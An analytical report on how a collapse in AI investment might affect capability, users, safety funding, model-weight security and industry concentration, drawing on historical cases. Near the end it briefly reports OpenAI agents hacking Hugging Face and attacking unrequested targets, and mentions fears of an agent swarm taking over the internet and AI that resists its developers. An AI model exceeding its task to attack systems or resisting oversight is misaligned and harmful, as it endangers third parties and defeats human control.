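An S-curve fit can also mislead in the other direction, by turning a coming crash into a plateau. The herd with the four-year delay, whose carrying capacity was 1,000, had 100 animals in year 0, 600 in year 4 and 2,550 in year 8. For three equally spaced counts N₀, N₁ and N₂, the ceiling of the S-curve that passes through them is

K = [N₁²(N₀ + N₂) − 2N₀N₁N₂] / (N₁² − N₀N₂)

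For this herd the result is about 6,170. The curve fits all three counts exactly and predicts about 5,070 animals in year 12. The actual herd is back at 1,000 by then and falls to 70 four years later.

More counts from the same eight years would help only a little. An S-curve never falls, so whatever data it is fitted to, it can only predict a higher or lower plateau. To predict the crash, an ecologist would need to know the delay or measure the food. Similarly, the lead times, unfilled orders and revenue of the companies involved in AI are better evidence of a possible overshoot in spending than the shape of any growth curve.

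Time horizons are a poor indicator of an overshoot because they measure the best models trained so far, and those models do not get worse when spending falls.

### What users could lose

The capability available to some users fell in 2026 even though spending was still rising. Developers ran into rate limits because of a shortage of computing. Other restrictions had nothing to do with computing or money. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also describes a US Commerce Department order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, which were still running for other users.

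A contraction in spending would also end subsidies from investors. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, the computing behind it costs $30, and investors pay the difference. If they stop, the developer has to raise the price by half or cut usage by a third. The effect might be brief, because the price of AI has been falling by a factor of 13 a year, which would offset a 50% increase in two months. But part of that fall comes from new chips and new research, and a contraction would slow both.

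Developers could also protect service to customers by cutting research. Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing for research and 40 for customers, and then loses 30. It can serve customers as before if it halves the computing it uses for research. A company short of cash has good reason to do this, since customers bring in money immediately. Users would notice little at first, but progress at the frontier would slow later.

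The largest models are more exposed to falling investment than small ones. If a model costs more to run than its users will pay, its owner can withdraw it and keep a cheaper one in service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The best model available to users would then be less capable than the best one already built.

The effects of a provider's failure depend on what it owned. Another company can buy a failed neocloud's chips and take over its customers. If a developer fails, its customers may lose a model that nobody else is allowed to run, at least until someone buys the weights. Open-weight models avoid this problem because any company with enough chips can offer them. Gartner's prediction about neoclouds runs to 2030, so 2026 offers little evidence of how smoothly such handovers would go.

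If spending fell because companies had built too much, there would be a surplus of chips. The price of renting them would drop, and anyone able to run an open-weight model could do so more cheaply than during the boom. A surplus would probably harm users less than a shortage, as long as owners kept the chips running.

Efficiency gains could also offset some loss of computing capacity. Each unit of computing could run about 1.8 times as many AI agents in November 2026 as a year earlier. If that continued for another year, computing in use could fall by 43% and still support the same number of agents. At half that rate of improvement, it could fall by about 25%.

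## What happened to technologies when investment collapsed

The calculations so far suggest that frontier capability would mostly survive a fall in spending. Several earlier technologies offer a check on this, because investment in them collapsed and enough figures exist to track their equipment, use and performance separately.

### British railways after 1847

In 1847 British investors put £43.9 million into building railways, about 7% of the country's GDP. (The $800 billion of AI capital expenditure in 2026 is roughly 2.5% of American GDP.) Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Five years later, railway investment had fallen by 78%. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

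| Year | Investment | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 7,336 | £15.0 million | £2,045 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 8,707 | £22.0 million | £2,527 |
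| 1860 | £10.9 million | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Britain's railway network grew by 86% during the five years in which investment collapsed, because lines took several years to build and Parliament had approved 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846 alone. In 1850 it approved only eight miles. Odlyzko adds that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it and earning nothing.

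People also used the railways more. UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018) gives 72.9 million passengers in 1850 and 153.5 million in 1860, while freight rose from 38 million to 88 million tons. The average speed of trains on important routes, measured in a straight line between towns, rose from about 23 miles an hour in 1850 to 28 in 1870.

Investors still did badly. Track grew faster than traffic, so revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and didn't pass its old level until 1856. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, once priced at £120, were down to £20 in late 1849. But a line could fail to repay the cost of building it and still earn more than it cost to run, so its owners had a reason to keep it open.

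Investment also recovered. After a smaller mania in the 1830s, it fell from £11.0 million in 1839 to £4.8 million in 1843. Many of the lines from that boom then did so well that people decided the crash had come too early, which encouraged the larger mania of the 1840s. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another mania, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s. Railway investment thus rose and fell repeatedly after overshooting, while the network grew longer every year from 1830 to 1860.

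### Telecommunications after 2000

The American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left a far larger surplus. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that long-distance fibre capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The length of fibre in the ground grew fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light through one fibre let each carry 100 times as much.

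Demand grew about fourfold. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Private data lines made up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and voice calls made up the other 45% and were growing by 10%. Four years at those rates gives

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, and applied that rate to the whole network. Traffic that doubled every three months would grow about 65,000-fold in four years. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) points out that technology and regulation had both just changed, which made forecasts highly uncertain.

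A company could forecast traffic correctly and still fail. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, says that the undersea cable company Global Crossing correctly expected traffic to double each year. It failed largely because it had assumed that competitors would find it hard to lay their own cables.

Spending on equipment fell quickly when the crash came. Jonathan McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a New York Fed paper, calculates that lower spending on communications equipment reduced the growth of American equipment investment by 3.9 percentage points in 2001. Communications equipment had made up about 12% of that investment, so spending on it must have fallen by roughly a third in a year. Investment in all equipment and software fell 8.8%, but the stock of equipment and software still grew by nearly 4%.

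Users, meanwhile, got more for less. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimates the traffic on American internet backbones each December:

| Year | Traffic, terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 |

Bandwidth prices were falling faster than traffic was growing. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that prices could fall 60% that year, after similar declines the year before. If traffic doubles while its price falls 60%, carriers earn 20% less from it (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). That helps explain how carriers could go bankrupt while their networks became busier. Total telecom services revenue kept rising, partly because of the mobile phone boom, and Odlyzko says the real crash was among suppliers. Worldwide,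 internet traffic grew almost 18-fold from 2000 to 2004, according to Cisco figures in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*.

Much of the surplus fibre probably never came into use, however. Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in mid-2001. Some idle fibre is normal, because carriers keep spare fibres in case one fails and leave room for growth, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. But Odlyzko's impression, from conversations rather than firm data, is that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came onto the market. They did pull the newer fibre through some of the empty conduits, the pipes that protect the cables.

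### The AI winters

AI research had two slumps in the twentieth century. In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a survey of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that AI had achieved much less than its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on small puzzles failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. After his report, public funding for AI in Britain continued at only a few universities. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, let a five-year speech recognition programme end in 1976 without funding a successor.

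The slump of the late 1980s was more commercial. Companies had been buying expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Many of these ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language for AI in the United States. Around 1987 the market for these machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed. Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp for much less money. Several manufacturers eventually went bankrupt, but users could still run Lisp programs on workstations.

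Figures for AI spending in these years are too patchy to set beside the railway data, but computer chess provides a long record of performance. Chess ratings depend on results against other rated players. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. The approximate ratings of leading programs were:

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 |
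| 1977 | Chess 4.6 | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |

The best chess programs gained about 40–60 rating points a year, with no obvious pause in either slump. In 1997 Deep Blue, which IBM developed from Deep Thought, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Chess makes the field look healthier than it was, though. Chess programs improved largely because faster hardware let them search more positions, and most of the money for that hardware came from customers who had no interest in AI. The programs also didn't need large budgets. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University started Deep Thought, for example.

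The more expensive projects suffered. By 1973 researchers in Edinburgh had a robot, Freddy, that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. The project ended after British funding ran out, and Freddy is now in a museum. Published methods lasted better than machines. Harpy, the most successful system from DARPA's speech programme, used beam search, a technique that is still common.

### An airliner that became harder to build

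The Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, is a rare case in which a company measurably got worse at making the same product. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, although Lockheed was still using the same factories.

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains the rise with a stock of experience, E, that decays when a company doesn't renew it:

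Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

L = A × E^(−0.63)

Here q is the number of planes finished in a month, L is the labour needed for one plane, and A is a constant. Benkard estimates that δ is 0.96, which means about 61% (0.96¹²) of the experience remains after a year. Experience is therefore lost faster than most machines wear out.

In this model, a year without production raises the labour needed for the next plane by 36%, and two years raise it by 85%. Steady production also takes more labour per plane at a lower rate, because experience settles at q/(1 − 0.96), or 25q, when output stays at q planes a month. A company that permanently cut production from 20 planes a year to 4 would eventually need 2.8 times as much labour for each plane.

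Lockheed lost experience mainly through its workforce. It laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them when orders recovered. Its union contract also let workers with more seniority take over other jobs, so a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten changes of position, and the people who moved had to be retrained. When Lockheed introduced a new version of the plane, only about 70% of the experience from the older versions carried over.

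Adding decay to the usual learning curve explained about four fifths of the variation that the curve alone had not. Benkard also tested other causes, including a 1977 strike, and none accounted for the rise nearly as well. Lockheed could still build the plane, but less efficiently and at a higher cost.

Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. At the time, researchers had documented it only in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises. These are labour-intensive businesses in which individual workers do most of the learning and many of them leave.

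### Concorde and the Moon landings

Two other capabilities disappeared from use altogether. One was supersonic passenger travel. Concorde carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Airlines once held options on more than 70 Concordes, but most withdrew as costs rose, fuel became expensive and governments restricted supersonic flight over land. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they flew seven each.

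The manufacturers completed the last Concorde in 1979, and the fleet kept flying just as fast until 2003. Flights ended after a fatal crash in 2000, a fall in demand and Airbus's decision to stop providing technical support for the aircraft. Engineers still knew how to build supersonic aircraft, since air forces never stopped using them, but too few passengers were willing to pay for a small, ageing fleet to justify supplying it with parts.

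The sixth and last Moon landing took place in December 1972, six years after NASA's budget peaked at $5.9 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, the budget was 28% below that peak in 1969, when astronauts first landed, and 45% below it by 1974. NASA had decided in 1968 to build no more of its Saturn V rockets, and in 1970 it cancelled three planned landings. Even so, NASA kept increasing what astronauts could do on the Moon for three years after the first landing, with longer stays and a car to drive, while its spending fell.

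A Saturn V could fly only once, so Moon landings could not continue for long without new production. The only customer was the US government, which had paid for the Apollo programme to win the race to the Moon and had already won it. The programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at contractors, and these workers moved on to other jobs. NASA kept the drawings, but when its engineers studied the rocket's F-1 engine again in 2012 and 2013, they had to take an old one apart because the original workers had fitted each engine by hand and had not recorded every adjustment.

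### The choice of cases

These cases are a biased sample, so they can't show whether capability usually survives. Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) notes that the biggest past bubbles involved technologies that are still familiar, such as radio, railways and the internet. Few people would remember a technology that vanished in the crash, so it would be missing from that list. Concorde and Apollo bias the sample the other way, since people remember them partly because nothing replaced them. A fair sample would include every technology in which investment fell by, say, half, whatever happened next.

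Whether a technology declined also depends on the measure. The fastest passenger flight across the Atlantic became slower when Concorde retired in 2003, but most passengers had never been able to afford it and were unaffected. During the AI winters, chess programs improved while the robot Freddy went into storage.

Spending also fell for different reasons. Railway and telecom companies built more than customers would pay for, whereas NASA had achieved its goal. Apollo is therefore evidence about what happens when funding falls, but not about overshoot. With so few cases, it is more useful to ask whether the conditions that preserved or ended each capability also apply to AI.

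### Which of these AI resembles

Existing AI models are more like the railways than Apollo. A developer can use the same weights repeatedly and copy them almost for free, whereas NASA needed a new rocket for every landing. Running a finished model also doesn't require the people who trained it. A model, like a railway line, can be worth operating even if it never earns back what it cost to create. AI also has very many paying users. The most expensive models are closer to Concorde, because they could work perfectly and still have too few customers willing to pay enough to cover their running costs.

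The comparison fits AI hardware less well. In Tech Brew's article, Odlyzko likens AI to the railway mania, after which the technology kept growing, but more slowly. But revenue per mile on British railways took 11 years to recover, and the track remained usable in the meantime. If AI chips last three to eight years, as assumed earlier, most of those from 2026 would be out of use by 2037. The buildings and grid connections that serve them are more like the telecom companies' conduits, since a later owner can use them for newer equipment.

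If AI spending collapsed today, progress in hardware would probably slow more than it did during the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s. Chess programmers could rely on faster computers then because other industries were paying for them. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a collapse in their spending would also remove much of the money for developing better ones.

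The L-1011 case is most relevant to training new frontier models. Only a few teams have run the largest training projects, and some of what they know about preventing and fixing failures is probably unpublished. If that experience decayed as fast as Lockheed's, a team would retain about 38% of it after a two-year pause.

Several differences from aircraft production suggest that AI developers would lose know-how more slowly. AI training relies more on computing and less on manual work, and much of the procedure exists as code. Teams can keep practising on smaller models. Engineers who leave one developer often join another, so the industry keeps their knowledge even if their old employer loses it. This would help less in a general contraction, when few developers were hiring. The most likely loss resembles Lockheed's. The next very large training run would still be possible, but it would take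 more failed attempts and more money than the original team would have needed.

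## What a spending crash would do to developers and their safety work

A developer that can no longer afford very large training runs may also cut safety work, such as testing and security. Outside organisations do some of this work, and most of them depend on donations. If AI investment fell sharply, both developers and outside organisations would find safety work harder to fund, though a crash would also remove some of the dangers that work addresses.

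### Donations that depend on AI shares

Much of the money for independent safety research comes from people who grew rich on technology shares, and a growing part of that money is held in AI shares. If those shares fall, donors have less to give and research groups have to shrink, which leaves fewer people outside the AI companies to check what those companies build.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If the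 nonprofit still holds the shares, its wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and it adds up to three shares for each one that employees pledge to charity. Its seven founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, recalculated the value of the company's and employees' commitments as the share price moved. The last row and most of the founders' column below simply scale the reported figures in proportion to the price:

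| Share price | Company fund, staff pledges and matching | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $95 (first day of trading) | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| $87.64 (two trading days later) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $41.50 (half the listing price) | $68 billion | $56 billion |

The day after closing at $87.64, the shares fell below $83 before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). The founders' pledge had been worth only about $80 billion in October, based on the last private price used in Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

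Most of these donors can't protect their gifts by selling early. Employees may have to wait up to 180 days after the listing and founders up to a year, so a crash in early 2027 would shrink the gifts before any charity received them. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which are not legally binding.

Still, the sums are so large that a crash might leave safety researchers with more money than they had before the boom. Even if Anthropic's shares fell 90% from the listing price, the company's charitable fund would hold about $7 billion, several times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The fund has broader aims and no announced timetable, so how much of that would go to safety is unknown.

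The organisations most at risk are those that expand before the money arrives. Coefficient Giving encourages early expansion because hiring takes time, but it warns that nobody knows how much new money will come or when. It recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist their developers. These multi-year grants would fund both organisations through a short slump. In a long one, both would have to ask donors who had become poorer to keep funding much larger budgets.

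Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' own share prices. Stan's example is Redwood's chief scientist, who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The AI safety field lost a donor to a company's collapse in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and its charitable fund closed within days. The fund had quickly become an important source of safety grants. FTX also involved fraud, so the case is better evidence of how suddenly funding can vanish than of how often that happens.

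A crash would also lower some costs of safety research. Coefficient Giving says its grantees need larger budgets for computing and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. Suppose a research group spends 40% of its budget on computing and 60% on staff. If the price of computing halved, the group could lose a fifth of its income and still do the same work. If AI companies also stopped hiring, it could recruit people it could not previously afford.

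### Less time for testing, or less reason to hurry

Testing a model before release costs some money, but the delay usually costs more. A company with $36 billion in the bank that loses $1 billion a month can survive for three years, and three extra months of testing use up a twelfth of that time. With $6 billion left, it can survive for only six months, and the same testing uses up half of that time. Managers who need a new product to attract customers or investors then have a strong reason to release it early.

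Companies close to bankruptcy also have less to lose from an accident. Suppose those three months of testing cost $300 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. For a company that could pay the full damages, the tests save $800 million on average, so they are worth doing. A company worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so the tests save its owners only $80 million on average, which is less than they cost, even though they protect the public just as much.

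Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court might order. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money if the disaster didn't frighten its investors. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same liability would be little more than 1% of what the company is worth. The boom has given Anthropic much more to lose from an accident, and a crash would take some of that away. But even after a 90% fall Anthropic would be worth around $150 billion, so being judgment-proof is a more serious problem for smaller developers.

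All this is inferred from incentives. Examples of developers cutting their testing because they were running out of money are much harder to find, partly because outsiders rarely know how much testing a company had planned.

Fast growth also creates pressure to avoid delays. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown by about 25% a month, so even a few weeks' delay can lose it a lot of business. Employees who own shares have a personal financial stake in this. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

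In a slump, rivals would have less money for large training runs, so a developer that waited would lose fewer customers to them. The overall effect probably depends on how bad the company's finances are. A developer that has to grow more slowly but expects to survive can be more careful than it was in the boom. The incentive to take risks is strongest for a company that may close within months.

Some developers would also look for new customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that struggling American developers would raise prices and seek more defence and national security work, where government money is more reliable. Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all already received Pentagon contracts in 2025. A developer that depended on one military customer would find it harder to refuse uses it considered unsafe.

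### Who gets the weights of a bankrupt developer

When an American company goes bankrupt, the company or a trustee who takes over can sell its property to pay creditors. A court must approve the sale, and the buyer usually gets the property free of earlier claims. An AI developer's most valuable property may be a file of model weights. A buyer could run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards.

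It is not always clear what the estate owns. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that an AI product can combine a company's own code with licensed data, other companies' services and weights from elsewhere. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that a company whose product is built on someone else's model often can't transfer the licence to a buyer without the owner's consent. Under the rule that some US courts follow, it can't even keep using the model during the bankruptcy unless the owner agrees. Frontier developers mostly train their own models, so they would face fewer of these obstacles to a sale.

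If US law protects model weights at all, it usually protects them as trade secrets, and only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Baker Donelson notes that companies in trouble have often already cut security spending and staff. Those cuts could make the weights easier to steal and, by weakening the trade secret claim, reduce their value to creditors.

A theft could do more harm than an ordinary sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves might run a stolen model without safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, even though some developers had made no public commitments on security. This record is mildly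 reassuring about normal times, but none of those developers was being wound up, with staff leaving and creditors arguing over who should pay for guards and software.

The rules for user data are more specific. A trustee generally can't sell personal data in breach of the company's privacy policy unless a court approves the sale after appointing a privacy ombudsman. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened over customers' data. The court approved a sale to a nonprofit linked to the company's founder, but held that state privacy laws still applied. Chat logs could raise similar disputes. The law firm Spencer Fane expects particular trouble if the buyer wants to train a model on them.

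Bankruptcy law provides no such ombudsman for dangerous capabilities. A court would mainly consider what creditors receive, so the winning bidder could have weak security or no safety staff. The US government can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds, but in 2013 it allowed Wanxiang, a Chinese company, to buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker. The part that did military work went to an American buyer. The government would probably be stricter about a frontier model.

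Courts have had little chance to settle any of this. The best-known AI bankruptcy so far, that of Builder.ai's parent company in 2025, was mostly about alleged fraud. The companies most likely to fail are also small and rely on other developers' models for their products. Google is in no danger of having its models auctioned in bankruptcy, and a leading start-up in difficulty would probably find a buyer before it had to file for bankruptcy.

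### Cheap chips in more hands

A glut would lower the price of renting computing power, and a failed company's creditors might sell its chips at a large discount. More people could then afford uses that only large companies can pay for now. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might manage 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

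The cost of the computing depends directly on the rent:

| Size of training run | At $2 an hour | At 50 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | $139 million | $35 million |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. After a crash, these thresholds would still cover models of the same size, but regulators might have many more developers to watch. As passed, the California law reserves its strictest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A newcomer that trained a powerful model on cheap chips, or an established developer whose business had shrunk, could fall below that figure.

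Computing is easier to supervise while a few companies buy most of the chips, because a government can ask Nvidia and the large cloud companies where the chips are. If hundreds of creditors and dealers resold used chips in small lots, the chips would be harder to trace or to keep out of countries under export controls.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, argues that surplus three-year-old chips sold at very low prices would not let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which could afford the latest hardware. Old chips also need buildings and power. Ten thousand H100s would take more than nine months to complete the larger run in the table and would draw roughly 14 megawatts, which would be hard to arrange without being noticed.

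But a group can be dangerous without competing with Google. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model already takes little computing, so cheaper chips would hardly affect that, but they would matter more for running models on a large scale. If the cost of renting chips falls by three quarters, an attacker using AI agents against computer networks can run four times as many for the same money, and so can the networks' defenders.

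The largest companies could prevent much of this spread by buying the surplus themselves. They have the buildings to house it, and in a crash they would be among the few buyers with cash.

### Fewer owners

The same process that would keep surplus chips from spreading widely would also concentrate the industry in fewer companies. The five largest owners of AI chips had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and would have more than 85% if they bought half of the rest. The market for models is also concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI received 89% of AI start-ups' revenue by May 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

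Failures would probably increase this concentration, because companies with other sources of profit can survive a downturn. US merger law can also make it easier for a competitor to buy a company that would otherwise close. The staff of failed developers might found new companies, but they would have to raise money when investment was scarce.

The state could also become an owner. In 2009 the US government took a 61% stake in the carmaker General Motors to keep it in business, and it sold its last shares in 2013. It might do the same for a developer whose models the armed forces relied on. Andrew Odlyzko expects a more general rescue, in which the Federal Reserve supports the financial system and the wealthy gain most from the recovery. He told the Bulletin that this could increase political polarisation.

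If a crash left fewer developers, fewer companies would have to agree before all of them could slow down. There would also be fewer independent teams to check one another's claims, and whoever controlled the remaining companies would have more power. A government that owned a developer would have to regulate its own investment.

### Whether a crash in America would help China

Chatham House argues that China could gain in the long run. American developers would raise their prices and turn to rich customers and the military. Chinese companies, which favour cheaper and more open models, would then win customers in developing countries. Once a country had built its public services around Chinese AI, switching would be expensive, and the dependence could expose it to espionage or a deliberate shutdown.

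An important part of this argument is that China is less exposed to a crash. Chatham House says Chinese AI companies draw on state funds and subsidies as well as private capital. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Bulletin, says China puts more emphasis on using AI in factories, transport and public services than on building frontier models for their own sake.

Chinese developers may be less exposed, but they have investors too, and two of the best known, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A worldwide loss of confidence in AI would make it harder for them to raise money, even if state funds made up part of the difference. Lee herself expects a crash to "deflate some froth on both sides".

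Language models' abilities have grown quickly since December 2025, when Chatham House gave a plateau in their performance as one reason to expect a crash. Too much spending or too little credit could still cause one. In that case, American developers would still have better models to sell than their Chinese competitors, who would have to win customers mainly on price.

Prices might not move as Chatham House expects either. Surplus chips would make open-weight models cheaper to run, even if developers raised the prices of their own models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American data centres could help spread Chinese AI by running it at low prices. That supports Chatham House's conclusion for a different reason, although a model running in an American data centre gives China less access to users' data than one running in China.

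A Chinese advantage is therefore plausible in cheap AI for developing countries, but less so in frontier models. Chatham House thinks a crash might lead to new American export controls, which could widen the gap in frontier models while encouraging China to develop its own chips.

### Organisations that can't easily go back

Businesses increasingly use AI in essential work, and Klauber, Townsell and Grossi (2026), in *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt*, expect that some AI suppliers will inevitably fail. A customer may then no longer have the staff to do the work by hand. Suppose a company receives 10,000 enquiries a day, of which an AI service answers 8,000 and 20 employees answer 100 each. If the service stopped overnight, the company would need 80 more employees, and until it had hired and trained them it could answer only a fifth of its enquiries.

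If an AI service disappeared, a shop that relied on it would have unhappy customers. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent cases, or a utility that uses it to detect intruders on its network, could put people in danger.

If an AI developer goes bankrupt, a customer's legal position depends on what it bought. Baker Donelson explains that a company that licensed the model's weights can probably keep using them as long as it keeps paying. Most customers buy only access to a model that runs on someone else's chips. They have weaker legal protection, and a right to use the service would help them little if nobody could pay to run it.

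Some customers now ask for escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the model's weights and releases it if the developer becomes insolvent. A hospital could then keep using the model if it had enough chips to run it, or a cloud company to run it on the hospital's behalf. But each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, so escrow is better suited to a model for ordinary business tasks than to one that can find weaknesses in secure networks.

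*Deployment Corrections* (2023), which considers how developers could withdraw a dangerous model in an emergency, recommends offering customers a substitute, such as an earlier model, especially where safety depends on the service. Bankruptcy makes this harder because the company that should provide the substitute may be closing. Customers can arrange a second supplier in advance, but they need to test the replacement on their own work because it may make mistakes in cases that the first model handled well. Customers in a hurry might also choose a cheap open-weight model without the old service's safeguards.

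Customers would probably get some warning of most failures. A bankrupt company can often keep operating while it looks for a buyer, and a working service with paying customers is worth more than a closed one. Surplus chips would also make it easier for other suppliers to take on new customers than during the shortages of 2026.

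## Which growth pattern leaves more time to prepare

A crash would make safety research harder to fund, but it might also give researchers more time before AI becomes much more capable. How useful that time is depends on what they can study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing either. He thinks one or two extra years of research on today's models would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

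Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If he is right, an investment slump of two or three years would be far too short, though it might be long enough on Amodei's view.

Extra time also helps less if dangers appear suddenly or governments stop paying attention. The four growth patterns differ in all these respects:

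| Pattern | How much time does safety research get? | Do dangers appear gradually? | Do institutions keep paying attention? | How sudden could the next advance be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fast growth | Least | Mostly, but only months apart | Yes, while new models and incidents keep coming | Fairly sudden at times |
| Smooth plateau | Most | Yes, as existing models spread | To misuse, but less to future models | Very sudden if someone finds a much better method |
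| Bust with slower capability growth | More, but with less money | Yes, and more slowly than before | Less, and mostly to financial losses | Small while money is short |
| Bust, then renewed boom | More at first, then little | Slowly, then quickly | Perhaps too late | Perhaps a year's progress in a few months |

### Continued fast growth

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the finding is right, Anthropic's models now advance as much during a one-year safety project as they would have in two years at the old pace.

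Fast growth does keep producing warnings. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could control enough computers to take over the internet. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

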